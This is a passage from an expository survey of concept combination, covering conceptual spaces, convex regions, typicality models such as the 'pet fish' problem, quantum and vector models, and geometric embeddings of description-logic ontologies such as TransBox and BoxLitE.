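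Star-shaped regions are an improvement, but a limited one. If a seven-year-old of 120 cm is in the central area and a newborn of 50 cm is a child, then the region must contain the whole box between them, including a newborn of 120 cm. Adding more boxes doesn't help, because the definition of a star-shaped region still requires the box between these two points. Bechberger and Kühnberger acknowledge that their regions only approximate the diagonal band, and don't claim that star-shaped regions are psychologically realistic.

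### Similarity in two directions

All these proposals assume that dissimilarity behaves like distance. Amos Tversky, whose contrast rule Smith and colleagues used to compare apples with prototypes, argued in 1977 that it does not. Distance is the same in both directions, but when he asked 69 people which statement they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 chose the reverse. Other people rated the similarity of such pairs and tended to give higher ratings when the less prominent country came first.

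Tversky also doubted the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union because of its politics, yet Jamaica and the Soviet Union were not similar at all. If dissimilarity were a distance, the distance between Jamaica and the Soviet Union could not be greater than the sum of the other two distances. His contrast rule avoids both problems because it can give more weight to the features that only the first thing has than to those that only the second has, and it need not obey the triangle inequality.

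A defender of conceptual spaces can reply that the weights changed between comparisons. The formulas for distance satisfy the triangle inequality only while the weights stay fixed, and people presumably attend to geography when they compare Jamaica with Cuba and to politics when they compare Cuba with the Soviet Union. Similarly, a comparison with China may draw attention to different qualities than one with North Korea. This reply is plausible, but a theory whose weights can change with each comparison will fit almost any judgements unless something independent determines the weights.

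Asymmetry is only a small problem for the account of typicality, which uses the similarity of an item to a prototype, not the reverse. It is a bigger problem for the argument for convexity. If each prototype draws attention to different qualities, each has its own weights, and the squared terms in the proof no longer cancel. The boundaries between cells can then be curved, and the cells need not be convex even within a single domain.

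## Combining concepts by combining regions

If concepts are regions, they can be combined simply by taking the points that lie in both. Lieto and colleagues use this method to explain how Pina can be an excellent example of a polka-dot zebra but a poor example of a zebra. They represent "polka-dot zebra" by the intersection of the regions for zebras and polka-dot things. They measure typicality by closeness to the centre of this intersection, which may be far from the centres of the two original regions.

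### The centre of the overlap

In a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, zebras occupy the interval [0, 10] and polka-dot things occupy [9, 19]. Pina is at 9.5.

| Concept | Region | Centre | Pina's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | [0, 10] | 5 | 4.5 |
| Polka-dot thing | [9, 19] | 14 | 4.5 |
| Polka-dot zebra | [9, 10] | 9.5 | 0 |

Pina is near the edge of both original regions but at the centre of their overlap. This doesn't break the bound on conjunctions, because the bound applies to membership. Every point in the overlap is also in the region for zebras, so nothing can be a polka-dot zebra without being a zebra. Typicality is now a separate quantity, measured by distance from a centre, and the overlap has its own centre.

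Intersection can be repeated because the overlap of two convex regions is also convex. Intersecting the region for "polka-dot zebra" with the region for "old" gives "old polka-dot zebra". Voronoi cells are convex for the same reason, since each is an overlap of half-spaces. Intersecting regions corresponds to combining concepts with ⊓ in a description logic.

Oddly, however, measuring typicality by plain distance makes even the worst polka-dot zebra, at 9, a better example of a polka-dot zebra than of a zebra. This is because every point in [9, 10] is within 0.5 of the centre of the overlap and at least 4 from the centre for zebras. One could avoid this by dividing each distance by the distance from the region's centre to its edge. The animal at 9 then scores 0.8 for zebras and 1 for polka-dot zebras, where lower is more typical, so it is a better example of a zebra. Pina, with 0.9 for zebras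 and 0 for polka-dot zebras, is still a better example of a polka-dot zebra.

Intersection also cannot reproduce some of Hampton's findings. It gives "sports which are games" and "games which are sports" the same region, although people treat them differently. And since the overlap contains only items in both regions, intersection cannot account for overextension.

### One prototype, several regions

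The centre of the overlap depends on the whole of both regions, not just on their prototypes. The intervals [0, 10], [1, 9] and [3, 7] all have their centre at 5, but they combine differently with [8, 12], whose centre is 10:

| Region with its centre at 5 | Overlap with [8, 12] | Centre of the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 10] | [8, 10] | 9 |
| [1, 9] | [8, 9] | 8.5 |
| [3, 7] | none | none |

Someone who knows only that the two prototypes are at 5 and 10 cannot work out the prototype of the combination. Prototypes therefore still do not compose, and Fodor's premise holds. Regions do compose, because two regions determine their overlap and the overlap determines its centre. A theory that treats concepts as regions can therefore have both strict compositionality and a typicality ranking for every phrase whose regions overlap. Fodor could accept this calculation and still say that concepts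 are not prototypes.

If people form these regions by assigning each point to the nearest prototype, however, the region for zebras depends on which other animals they know. Suppose the zebra prototype is at 5 and the only other animal prototype is at 15, so the zebra region ends at 10. Someone who then learns about an animal whose prototype is at 11 will move the boundary to 8. Polka-dot zebras, which were between 9 and 10, become impossible, even though neither the zebra prototype nor the polka-dot prototype has changed.

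Geometry also does not answer Fodor's objection about fish tanks. The centre of the overlap is the middle of all possible pet fish, but people's idea of a typical pet fish presumably depends on the ones they have seen. The centre of the overlap would still be 9.5 even if nearly all real polka-dot zebras were at 9.9.

### When the regions do not overlap

If the region for lions contains only living animals, it does not overlap the region for stone things, so the region for "stone lion" is empty and has no centre. People still understand the phrase and can tell a good stone lion from a bad one. Lieto and Pozzato (2018), in *A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination*, list the stone lion and the porcelain cat among the combinations that the selective modification model and Kamp and Partee's account cannot handle.

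They also describe typical pets as warm and typical fish as not warm. Whether the regions for pets and fish overlap depends on what they contain. If the region for pets contains only things with the typical properties of pets, it contains no fish. If it contains every pet, it includes goldfish, so the regions overlap. But a convex region that includes both dogs and goldfish must also include everything between them, much of which nobody keeps as a pet.

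Bechberger and Kühnberger reduce the problem by giving their regions blurred edges. In *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017), they intersect "green" with "blue" to get the colours that are both green and blue to some degree. This is sensible for neighbouring colours, but it helps less with stone lions, because they are not alive to any degree.

### Purple bananas and red wine

Gärdenfors proposed replacing part of a region instead of intersecting it. According to *Hierarchical conceptual spaces for concept combination* (Lewis and Lawry, 2016), his rule replaces the head's region with the modifier's region in the domains that the two concepts share. Bechberger and Kühnberger do this for "purple banana" by removing the colour domain from "banana" and then intersecting the result with "purple". They intersect "green" and "apple" directly, since some apples are green. Replacement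 would give a stone lion the shape of a lion and the material of a stone.

This rule is close to the selective modification model, in which "red" takes all the votes for colour, and it has the same trouble with wooden spoons. It replaces metal with wood but doesn't make the spoon larger, and it replaces flesh with stone but leaves the lion eating meat. Unlike intersection, it also doesn't guarantee that the combined concept stays inside the noun's original region. A purple banana falls outside the region for bananas, and a stone lion falls outside the region for lions. People would probably accept that a stone lion is not a lion, but a purple banana is still a banana.

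Nouns are harder to combine than adjectives because they have regions in many domains. If every region of "pet" replaced the corresponding region of "fish", a pet fish would be warm and furry. Gärdenfors therefore uses the salience of each concept and property to determine which regions replace which. With suitable salience weights, a pet fish lives where pets live and has the body temperature of a fish. But choosing those weights requires already knowing these facts about pet fish, or using something like Hampton's principle that necessary properties override typical ones.

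The rule has a further part for phrases like "red wine", in which "red" does not have its usual meaning. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Meanings as Conceptual Structures*, pictures the colours as a spindle, with white and black at the tips, grey in the middle and the hues around the outside. The colours of wine fill only a small part of the spindle and serve as a contrast class, the range within which speakers contrast one wine with another. Gärdenfors maps the whole colour space onto this range while preserving its geometry, so "red" and "white" keep their relative positions. Similarly, people call skin "white" or "black" when it is closer to pink or brown.

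A one-dimensional version with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose that colours run from 0 to 100 and the colours of wine from 40 to 60. The mapping is then

x → 40 + 0.2x.

If "red" normally covers 70 to 90, it covers 54 to 58 for wine. None of these shades is red in the ordinary sense, but they have the same relative position among wine colours as red has among all colours. The new region is also convex, because the mapping only shrinks and shifts the old one.

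This resembles the recalibration that Kamp and Partee proposed for striped apples, but it answers Fodor's complaint about outside knowledge better. The range of colours that wine can have is part of the concept of wine, so the calculation uses only the two concepts in the phrase. The same calculation fails for purple bananas. Mapping all colours into the range that bananas normally have turns "purple" into a shade of green, yellow or brown. To avoid this, a person must know beforehand that "purple" has its ordinary meaning in "purple banana" but "red" does not in "red wine".

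Lewis and Lawry treat "red wine" as partly a matter of convention. They propose that people combine "wine-coloured" with "red" to get "wine red", and learn that the "red" in "red wine" refers to this colour. Someone who hears the phrase for the first time may guess the wrong colour. Their account is plausible for wine, but it means that people learn the phrase's meaning instead of working it out.

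### Counting what is missing

In Martha Lewis and Jonathan Lawry's model, a thing can belong to a combined concept to some degree even if it lacks part of what the concept requires. The model starts with simple properties such as "furry", each with a prototype in its own domain. A thing has the property if its distance from the prototype is within a threshold. People are unsure where the threshold is, so the model treats it as random. The degree to which something is furry is the probability that the threshold is large enough to include it. Unlike the cells of a Voronoi tessellation, the regions these properties cover can overlap, and they can leave gaps for things nobody has classified yet, such as the duck-billed platypus when Western scientists first saw it.

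The model is hierarchical because these properties become the dimensions of a new space. A thing has the value 1 on a dimension if it has the property and 0 if it lacks it. Its distance from the ideal member is the total weight of the properties on which the two differ, and another random threshold sets the largest acceptable distance. Whole concepts can in turn become dimensions of a higher space, where "pet" combines with "fish".

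Suppose that an item belongs to concept A to degree a and to concept B to degree b. Let A have weight λ and B have weight 1 − λ, and let Δ(u) be the probability that the threshold exceeds u. The item's degree of membership in the combination is then

ab + Δ(λ)(1 − a)b + Δ(1 − λ)a(1 − b) + Δ(1)(1 − a)(1 − b).

The four terms cover the cases in which the item is both A and B, only B, only A, and neither. For example, an item that is only B is at distance λ from the ideal, so it is acceptable only if the threshold exceeds λ.

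Lewis and Lawry draw the threshold uniformly from the range 0 to t. When t is 1, the formula simplifies to λa + (1 − λ)b, a weighted average. This average produces overextension because it is higher than the lower of the two degrees. When t is greater than 1, the result can exceed both degrees, as in the guppy effect.

Their example is a goldfish. Living in a house has weight 0.6 for pets and being furry 0.4, while living in water and being scaly each have weight 0.5 for fish. The goldfish lives in a house and in water, is not furry, and is scaly to degree 0.25, so it is a pet to degree 0.6 and a fish to degree 0.625. With equal weights for the two concepts and t = 1.25, Δ(0.5) is 0.6 and Δ(1) is 0.2. Its degree as a pet fish is

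0.375 + 0.15 + 0.135 + 0.03 = 0.69.

This is higher than its degree as a pet or as a fish, and higher than the 0.6 that a cat and a cod each get as pet fish.

Lewis and Lawry acknowledge that the result is fragile. If the weights for pets are 0.75 and 0.25, the goldfish scores 0.75 both as a pet and as a pet fish, and the effect disappears. Something furry and scaly that lives in both a house and water would score higher than the goldfish, and even a tree is a pet fish to degree 0.2. To exclude the tree, they suggest a threshold that never exceeds 1, with a distribution for which Δ(u) = 1 − u². This reduces the tree's score to 0 and raises the goldfish's to 0.73, but it also raises the cat's to 0.75, which makes the cat a better pet fish than the goldfish.

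The model does better with Hampton's data on how far items such as penguins and cockatoos belong to "birds which are pets". Hampton predicted membership in the combination with a regression that has four adjustable numbers:

k₁a + k₂b + k₃ab + k₄.

Lewis and Lawry adjust only λ and t, and report a comparable fit on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The fit is similar because their formula, when multiplied out, is also a constant plus multiples of a, b and ab, which makes it Hampton's regression with restrictions on the four coefficients. The restrictions worsen the fit so little that this is some evidence for the model. However, the formula uses only an item's two scores, and the round square example showed that these are not enough. It can distinguish a round square from a round circle only if the fitted values of λ or t differ between the two phrases.

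Lewis and Lawry also want to explain emergent properties, such as living in cages for pet birds. They measure a property's importance by the probability that the threshold is too small for the concept to apply to anything that lacks the property. If a property has importance m for one concept and n for the other, its importance for the combination can be at most m + n − mn. Two importances of 0.1 therefore give at most 0.19, and two of 0 give 0. So the model can strengthen a property that already has some importance, but it cannot make cages typical of pet birds if they have almost no importance for either pets or birds. Lewis and Lawry admit that they have not explained how a combination can gain some properties and lose others at the same time. They also assume that the two prototypes do not contradict each other, and leave conflicts such as pets being warm and fish being cold for later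 work.

### Vectors and quantum states

Other models represent concepts as vectors, which are lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows in a space. Diederik Aerts and Liane Gabora borrowed the mathematics of quantum theory to do this. In Lewis and Lawry's summary, a concept is in a "ground state" until a context changes it. A guppy is not typical of "pet" when "pet" is in its ground state, but it is typical in the context "the pet is a fish".

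Quantum models can also break the bound on conjunctions, because they add an interference term to the usual probabilities. *Context and Interference Effects in the Combinations of Natural Concepts* (2016) gives the example of mint, which people rated higher as "food and plant" than as either one alone. No classical probabilities fit such ratings. *The Pet-Fish problem on the World-Wide Web* (2010) reports a similar effect on the web and explains it with a quantum model of meaning. But ordinary conditional probabilities also allow this effect if it is just that "guppy" occurs more often near "pet fish" than near "fish".

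The flexibility of these models is also their weakness. In *Quantum Structure in Cognition* (2008), Aerts models one of Hampton's findings, that a library is a building to degree 0.95, a dwelling to degree 0.175, and both to degree 0.3077. The classical part of the model gives 0.175 for the combination, and the quantum part gives 0.9503. Weighting them at about 83% and 17% produces the observed figure. But the model uses a vector with eight components, chosen for this one item, to fit only three ratings. It shows that quantum mathematics can describe the ratings, but it does not explain why the quantum part should have a weight of 17% for a library.

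Coecke and Lewis (2015), in *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon*, object that quantum models also give combined concepts too many dimensions. These models usually combine concepts with a tensor product, which multiplies the numbers of dimensions. If "pet" and "fish" have six dimensions each, "pet fish" has 36, so one can't directly compare it with "fish". Coecke and Lewis instead use grammar to keep all the concepts in one space. In "pet fish", they treat "pet" as an adjective that changes the vector for "fish".

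To build the adjective, they add up the vectors of things that people call pets, which in their example are a dog, a cat and a goldfish. They then multiply the result by the vector for "fish", one attribute at a time. With their invented weights, the calculation is:

| Attribute | "Pet" as an adjective | Fish | Pet fish | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cared for | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Vicious | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |
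| Fluffy | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives in the sea | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives in a house | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Coecke and Lewis measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Goldfish has a similarity of 0.94 to "pet fish", 0.73 to "pet" and 0.60 to "fish", so the guppy effect appears without any interference term.

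The result depends on including the goldfish among the pets. If we build the adjective from the dog and the cat alone, the goldfish's similarity to "pet fish" drops to 0.60, below its similarity to "pet". The calculation is strictly compositional, but it works because the vector for "pet" already contains information about a pet fish. Del Pinal's account had a similar difficulty with ornamental fish.

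Coecke and Lewis also model the longer phrases that Hampton used, such as "pet which is a fish". They represent "is" by a table of weights for how strongly each property goes with every other. The order of the nouns then matters, as it did for Hampton's subjects. The model reproduces his data on the importance of properties almost perfectly, but for k properties it has k² adjustable weights and only 2k figures to fit. With 20 properties, that is 400 weights for 40 figures. Coecke and Lewis acknowledge that the fit has no statistical significance.

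In *Interacting Conceptual Spaces* (2016), Bolt and colleagues apply the same grammatical method to Gärdenfors's convex regions. They wanted a method that would also work for other types of word, because earlier geometric models mostly combined nouns with nouns. They represent a noun as a convex region and a word that acts on nouns as a convex relation, which links points to other points and turns convex regions into convex regions.

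Intersection and replacement are both relations of this kind. Intersecting bananas with "yellow" links each yellow point to itself and leaves out all the others. Making bananas purple links each point to every purple point that matches it in all other respects. The method therefore guarantees that the phrase has a convex region if any points remain, but it does not determine which relation an adjective expresses. The word's meaning has to determine that, and if "purple" intersects with grapes but replaces the colour of bananas, one relation is not enough for it.

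## Which logical operations convex regions cannot express

Intersecting convex regions works for concepts joined by "and", such as "striped apple". With some additions, convex regions can also express concepts like "has a parent who is a doctor". But they generally cannot express "or" or "not", which people use to form concepts such as "chair or butterfly" and "not a cat". A description logic can have a symbol for each of these operations.

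### "And", "or" and "not"

The overlap of two convex regions is convex because the line segment between any two points in the overlap stays inside both regions. Voronoi cells are convex for the same reason.

"Or" corresponds to the union of two regions, which may not be convex. Suppose chairs occupy the interval [0, 2] on some dimension and butterflies occupy [8, 10]. The union contains 1 and 9 but not 5, which lies between them. Filling in the gap gives the convex hull, [0, 10], but this includes the points between 2 and 8, which are neither chairs nor butterflies.

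"Not" corresponds to the complement, which is everything outside the region. If cats occupy [4, 6], the complement includes 3 and 7 but not 5, which lies between them, so it isn't convex. A concept and its complement are both convex only if a single flat boundary separates them, as when "tall" covers every height above 180 cm. "Pink if it's square" means "pink or not square", so it uses both "or" and "not", neither of which always produces a convex region.

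A region like the complement of "cat" has no meaningful centre. If the dimension runs from 0 to 10, the average position of everything outside the "cat" region is 5, which is also the position of the most typical cat. If it runs from 0 to 20, the average moves to about 10.6, although nothing about cats has changed. This fits Fodor's observation that "not a cat" has no prototype. One can still rank things as non-cats by their distance from the centre of the "cat" region, as Hampton and Jönsson suggested, but the ranking depends on the centre of a different concept.

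### Relations as regions of pairs

Description logics write "has a parent who is a doctor" as ∃hasParent.Doctor. This concept applies to x if some y is both a parent of x and a doctor. The region for doctors does not determine which people have a doctor as a parent, because it contains no information about who is whose parent.

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, represent each individual as a point with n coordinates and each relation as a region in 2n-dimensional space. A relation holds between two individuals if the point formed by listing the first individual's coordinates and then the second's lies in the relation's region.

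Suppose people lie on a single dimension, doctors occupy [8, 10], and y can be a parent of x if y is 2 to 3 higher than x. The relation is a diagonal band in a plane, and ∃hasParent.Doctor is the interval [5, 8]. Someone at 5 can have a parent at 8, and someone at 8 can have a parent at 10.

If the regions for doctors and for the relation are convex, the region for things that have a doctor as a parent is convex too. Suppose that x₁ has a doctor y₁ as a parent and x₂ has a doctor y₂ as a parent. Because the relation is convex, the point halfway between x₁ and x₂ has the point halfway between y₁ and y₂ as a parent. That parent is a doctor because the region for doctors is convex. The same reasoning applies to every other point on the line segment between x₁ and x₂.

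"Has only doctors as parents" is harder, because in logic it also applies to anything that has no parents. If only points between 4 and 8 have parents, the points at 3 and 9 qualify, but the point at 5, which lies between them, does not, because it can have a parent at 7 who is not a doctor.

### Husbands, wives and cousins

Knowledge graphs are databases of facts such as "Anna is married to Paul". Embedding methods place the individuals in a space to predict missing facts. One of the best known, TransE, represents a relation as an arrow. The relation holds between two individuals if following the arrow from the first leads close to the second.

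Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert show that arrows cannot represent even simple rules about marriage. Suppose that every wife has a husband who is married to her, that anyone a wife is married to is a husband, and that nobody is both a husband and a wife. If a husband is at 0 and the arrow for "married to" has length 1, his wife is at 1. The same arrow leads from her to 2, so a husband must also be at 2. Since the region for husbands is convex and contains 0 and 2, it also contains the wife at 1, which contradicts the rule that nobody is both. Allowing a convex set of arrows instead of a single arrow does not solve the problem.

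Another group of methods, including DistMult and ComplEx, represents a relation as a matrix of weights. The program uses the matrix to calculate a score for two individuals, and accepts the relation between them if the score passes a threshold. ComplEx can store any set of facts if it has enough dimensions, but these models also have trouble representing rules. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that if one relation implies another in such a model, one matrix must be a multiple of the other. The relations that imply a given relation therefore form at most two chains, in which each relation implies the next. For example, "sister of", "cousin of" and "uncle of" all imply "related to", so at least two of them must share a chain. The model may then conclude that all sisters are cousins.

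### Rules that convex regions represent exactly

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that arbitrary convex regions can exactly represent quasi-chained rules, in which each condition shares at most one variable with the conditions before it. For example, the two conditions in "if x is a wife and x is married to y, then y is a husband" share only x. For any finite set of individuals and facts that obeys such rules, there are convex regions that make exactly those facts true of those individuals. The rules also hold for any points added later.

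To construct the regions, they give each individual its own dimension, on which it has the value 1 and all others have 0. The region for a concept is the convex hull of its members, and the region for a relation is the convex hull of its pairs. No other individual or pair falls inside a region, because a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 is never in the convex hull of other such points.

Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2023), in *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings*, prove a related result for ELH, which extends the description logic EL by letting one relation imply another. EL has "and" and "some" but not "or", "not" or "only", and many biomedical ontologies use it because programs can reason with it quickly. Every ELH ontology whose statements are in a standard short form has a convex model in which an inclusion between concepts holds only if it follows from the ontology.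 Lacerda and colleagues call this property strong faithfulness, and show that one dimension is not always enough for it. They also point out that the same strictness about individuals is undesirable for predicting missing facts, because the model could then never predict a new one.

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert's construction represents the logic correctly but loses information about similarity. Every individual is √2 from every other. Each member of a concept with n members is √(1 − 1/n) from their average position, so a penguin is exactly as close to the centre of the birds as a robin is.

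A space with fewer dimensions can represent similarity better, but it cannot represent every combination of concepts. Suppose a canteen lets people take any two of soup, salad and dessert, but not all three. If each item is an interval on a line, the three intervals must overlap in pairs. Three such intervals always share a point, which would represent someone who takes all three items. In a plane, three convex regions can overlap in pairs around a hole. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that if any n − 1 of n concepts can apply together but all n cannot, the space needs at least n − 1 dimensions.

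Convex regions cannot express some rules, however many dimensions the space has. Suppose that Ann and Bob each trust themselves and distrust each other, and that nobody can both trust and distrust the same person. If Ann is at 0 and Bob at 1, the region for trust contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the region for distrust contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). Because both regions are convex, both contain the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), so a person at 0.5 would both trust and distrust himself. The rule "x cannot both trust and distrust y" is not quasi-chained, because its two conditions share both x and y.

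Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert suggest first mapping the pairs into another space with a function that need not preserve straight lines. If the function can be anything, this works for any set of facts with a finite model. But the function may then just list which pairs are related, in which case the individuals' positions have no effect on the result.

### Negation with cones

*Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 model in which Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter recovered negation by using cones. A convex cone is a convex region that spreads outwards from the origin without end, like a beam of light. The negation of a cone is its polar cone, which contains every point whose direction is at least 90 degrees away from every point in the original. If cats occupy the quarter of a plane where both coordinates are positive, non-cats occupy the quarter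 where both are negative. Points in the other two quarters belong to neither region, which is useful when nobody knows whether something is a cat.

"A or B" means "not (not A and not B)". Suppose A is a ray pointing right and B is a ray pointing up. "A or B" is the whole quarter-plane between them, so it includes the diagonal ray C, although C belongs to neither A nor B. "C and (A or B)" is therefore C, while "(C and A) or (C and B)" is empty. In ordinary logic, these two expressions are equivalent by the distributive law. According to *Orthologics for Cones* (2020), closed cones in general lead to logics without this law.

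Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter keep the law by using only cones aligned with the axes, which excludes the diagonal ray. On each dimension, such a cone allows all numbers, only those from 0 up, only those from 0 down, or only 0. *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023) notes that intersection, negation and projection turn axis-aligned cones into axis-aligned cones. This is enough for ALC, a description logic with "and", "or", "not", "some" and "only". For "only", the model uses the smallest axis-aligned cone containing the points that satisfy it, so the cone may include other points. Bourgaux and colleagues found that cones had most of the logical properties they examined, although nobody had implemented the method.

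Cones have no centre, so typicality can't be distance from one. It could be the angle from the middle of the cone. The most typical non-cat would then point directly away from the most typical cat. This resembles Hampton and Jönsson's suggestion, but it works badly if the dimensions are ordinary qualities. If they are furriness and meowing, a dog is positive on the first and negative on the second, so it is neither a cat nor a non-cat. To classify the dog correctly, a designer has to choose dimensions that suit the logic, and people may not judge how similar animals are by those dimensions.

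### Boxes for EL

Most implemented methods for EL use balls or boxes. Balls have a natural centre, but the overlap of two balls is a lens, not a ball. The overlap of two boxes is a box.

Yang, Chen and Sattler (2024), in *TransBox*, extended boxes to "some" and to chains of relations such as "parent of a parent". A concept's box has a centre c and an offset o, which is half its width on each dimension. A relation has a box too, which contains the permitted differences between the two individuals. For a relation r and a concept B, the box for ∃r.B has

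centre c(r) + c(B) and offset o(r) + o(B).

In the earlier example, the box for doctors has centre 9 and offset 1. A child's position minus a parent's is between −3 and −2, so the relation has centre −2.5 and offset 0.5. Adding the centres and adding the offsets gives centre 6.5 and offset 1.5, which is again the interval [5, 8]. Adding the relation's centre and offset a second time gives centre 4 and offset 2 for "has a grandparent who is a doctor".

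Every such concept therefore has a centre, which one could treat as a prototype. But training does not make typical members lie near the centre, because the training data are ontologies, which do not record which members people find typical.

Yang and colleagues tested TransBox on completing inclusions that contained complex concepts. On the Gene Ontology, the median rank of the right answer was 30, compared with 982 and 1,035 for two earlier box methods, BoxEL and ELBE. On an anatomy ontology, it was 7, compared with 1,020 and 995. TransBox did worse than Box²EL on simple inclusions, with a median rank of 1,503 against 86 on the Gene Ontology, but Box²EL cannot build boxes for complex concepts. Yang and colleagues also prove that a TransBox embedding satisfies the whole ontology if training reduces the error for every statement to zero.

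Two boxes intersect only if they overlap on every dimension, so two random boxes in a 50-dimensional space almost never intersect. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a box be empty on some dimensions and counting two boxes as disjoint only if they overlap on no dimension. Under this convention, "stone lion" would have a box that is empty only on the dimensions where stone things and lions conflict. But nothing with a value on those dimensions could be in the box, so it would exclude actual stone statues.

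### A substitute for the complement

*BoxLitE* (Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) adds a form of negation to boxes. If a concept's box runs from L to U on some dimension, the box for its negation runs from −s − L to s − U, where s is a constant. The full definition also leaves a small margin at the edges. With s = 4, a box for cats from −4 to −2 gives a box for non-cats from 0 to 6. A point at −1 is in neither box, so its status is unknown. The centre of the non-cat box is 3, the mirror image of the cat box's centre at −3.

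The two boxes could overlap if the cats were near 0, so Lourenço and colleagues give each concept its own dimension, on which its box must be far enough from 0. These dimensions keep the logic consistent but need not correspond to any quality.

BoxLitE uses a description logic called DL-Lite, which does not allow "and" on the left of an inclusion. DL-Lite can express that every pet fish is a pet and that every pet fish is a fish, but not that everything that is both a pet and a fish is a pet fish. Lourenço and colleagues accept this limit because they want the training problem itself to be convex, meaning that the average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Suppose the overlap of boxes C and D must end at or below 0 along one axis. The overlap ends at the smaller of the two boxes' upper ends, so upper ends of 1 and 0 are acceptable, and so are 0 and 1. Their average is not acceptable,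 because both boxes, and therefore the overlap, would end at 0.5.

In return, every solution that meets the constraints, even a suboptimal one, satisfies all the ontology's inclusions. Lourenço and colleagues prove that any consistent DL-Lite ontology, together with its facts, has a box model that satisfies both and never makes a contradictory statement true.

They tested BoxLitE on four sets of family relationships, alongside three methods that learned from the facts without the ontology. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which average 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so higher is better:

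| Individuals | BoxLitE | BoxE | RotatE | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 0.720 | 0.826 | 0.474 | 0.322 |
| 233 | 0.549 | 0.432 | 0.209 | 0.341 |
| 368 | 0.433 | 0.894 | 0.177 | 0.184 |
| 895 | 0.444 | 0.626 | 0.245 | 0.134 |

BoxLitE beat BoxE only once, even though it had the ontology and BoxE did not. Lourenço and colleagues suspect this is partly because they used a simpler method to tune the settings.

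BoxLitE scores a member of a concept by its distance from the nearest wall of the box, not from the centre. This would be a poor measure of typicality because it follows Zadeh's minimum rule again: if a point is inside two boxes, its distance from the nearest wall of their overlap is the smaller of its distances from the nearest wall of each box. Pina the polka-dot zebra, at 9.5, is 0.5 from the nearest wall of both the zebras' interval [0, 10] and the overlap [9, 10], so this measure makes her no more typical as a polka-dot zebra than as a zebra. Distance from the centre correctly makes her more typical as a polka-dot zebra.

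### What trained models do

Training may not find a faithful model even when one has been proved to exist. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, tested seven embedding methods on EL ontologies, using statements that the ontology implies, contradicts, or leaves open. A faithful model should score the implied statements highest and the contradicted ones lowest.

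None of the seven methods reliably scored contradictions below open statements. TransE had the best mean reciprocal rank, 0.20, for simple inclusions in a pizza ontology. But when Mashkova and Hoehndorf paired contradictions with open statements, TransE scored the contradiction at least as high in 61% of the pairs. Box²EL did so in 60%, and ComplEx, the best method on this test, in 45%.

Inclusions with "and" on the left gave the worst results. Two methods that use balls scored between 0.02 and 0.05 at telling true inclusions from contradictory ones, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, so they almost always ranked contradictory inclusions above true ones. Box²EL scored 0.39. Mashkova and Hoehndorf attribute the ball methods' low scores to their released code, which ignores the size of the concept on the right, rather than to the geometry of balls.

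Methods like these usually learn from random statements treated as false, although the ontology neither implies nor rules out many of them. When Mashkova and Hoehndorf replaced these with statements that contradict the ontology, three methods designed for ontologies made fewer ordering mistakes in all 12 settings. In most settings, however, the models still misordered more than 43% of the test triples, which contain one statement of each kind.

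## Adding typicality to description logic

A standard description logic can express that all birds have feathers, but it cannot express that birds usually fly. Some systems that came before description logics could express this.

### How ontologies lost their exceptions

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, AI researchers stored knowledge in semantic networks, which link concepts such as "canary" and "bird". They also used frames, which Marvin Minsky described in 1975 as structures for storing knowledge, including what a kind of thing is usually like. In these systems a concept inherited the properties of more general concepts unless a designer entered an exception. A program could assume that birds fly and still record that penguins do not.

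Frixione and Lieto explain that these systems lacked a precise definition, which made it almost impossible to prove anything about them. Researchers who tried to supply one found exceptions hard to reconcile with a compositional semantics, and often gave up the exceptions. The systems that grew out of one called KL-ONE left out exceptions. Description logics and OWL, the Web Ontology Language, descend from those systems.

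Ronald Brachman, one of KL-ONE's designers, argued in 1985 that exceptions interfere above all with classification, working out where a concept belongs among the others. For example, a program that defines a triangle as a polygon with three sides can infer that a polygon with three equal sides is a kind of triangle. It could not infer this if triangles only usually had three sides, because a three-sided polygon might then be something else.

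Making classification reliable also made descriptions vague. Frixione and Lieto's sample entry for "dog" allows any number of limbs and either one tail or none, because some dogs have lost a leg or a tail.

Researchers have tried several ways to restore the lost information. Fuzzy versions of OWL allow degrees of membership, but if typicality is the degree of membership, they face Osherson and Smith's objection. Probabilistic versions can state that a randomly chosen student has at least a 70% probability of using social networks, but this doesn't determine the probability when "student" is combined with another concept. Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder added default rules in 1995, but had to restrict them to individuals named in the knowledge base. Others attached notes about typical properties to OWL concepts, but reasoning programs ignore these notes.

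Exceptions also require nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a reasoner may withdraw a conclusion after learning more. Pat Hayes called such reasoning "unsafe on the web" in 2001, presumably because another page can always supply more information. Frixione and Lieto nevertheless held in 2012 that logic and prototypes are not necessarily incompatible, although they knew of no general description logic that could represent prototypes.

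### A symbol for "typical"

Laura Giordano, Gian Luca Pozzato and colleagues had by then begun to develop a logic with a typicality operator, T. The concept T(C) applies only to the most normal members of C, so T(Bird) ⊑ Flier means that typical birds fly. It is not made false by penguins, because they are not typical birds.

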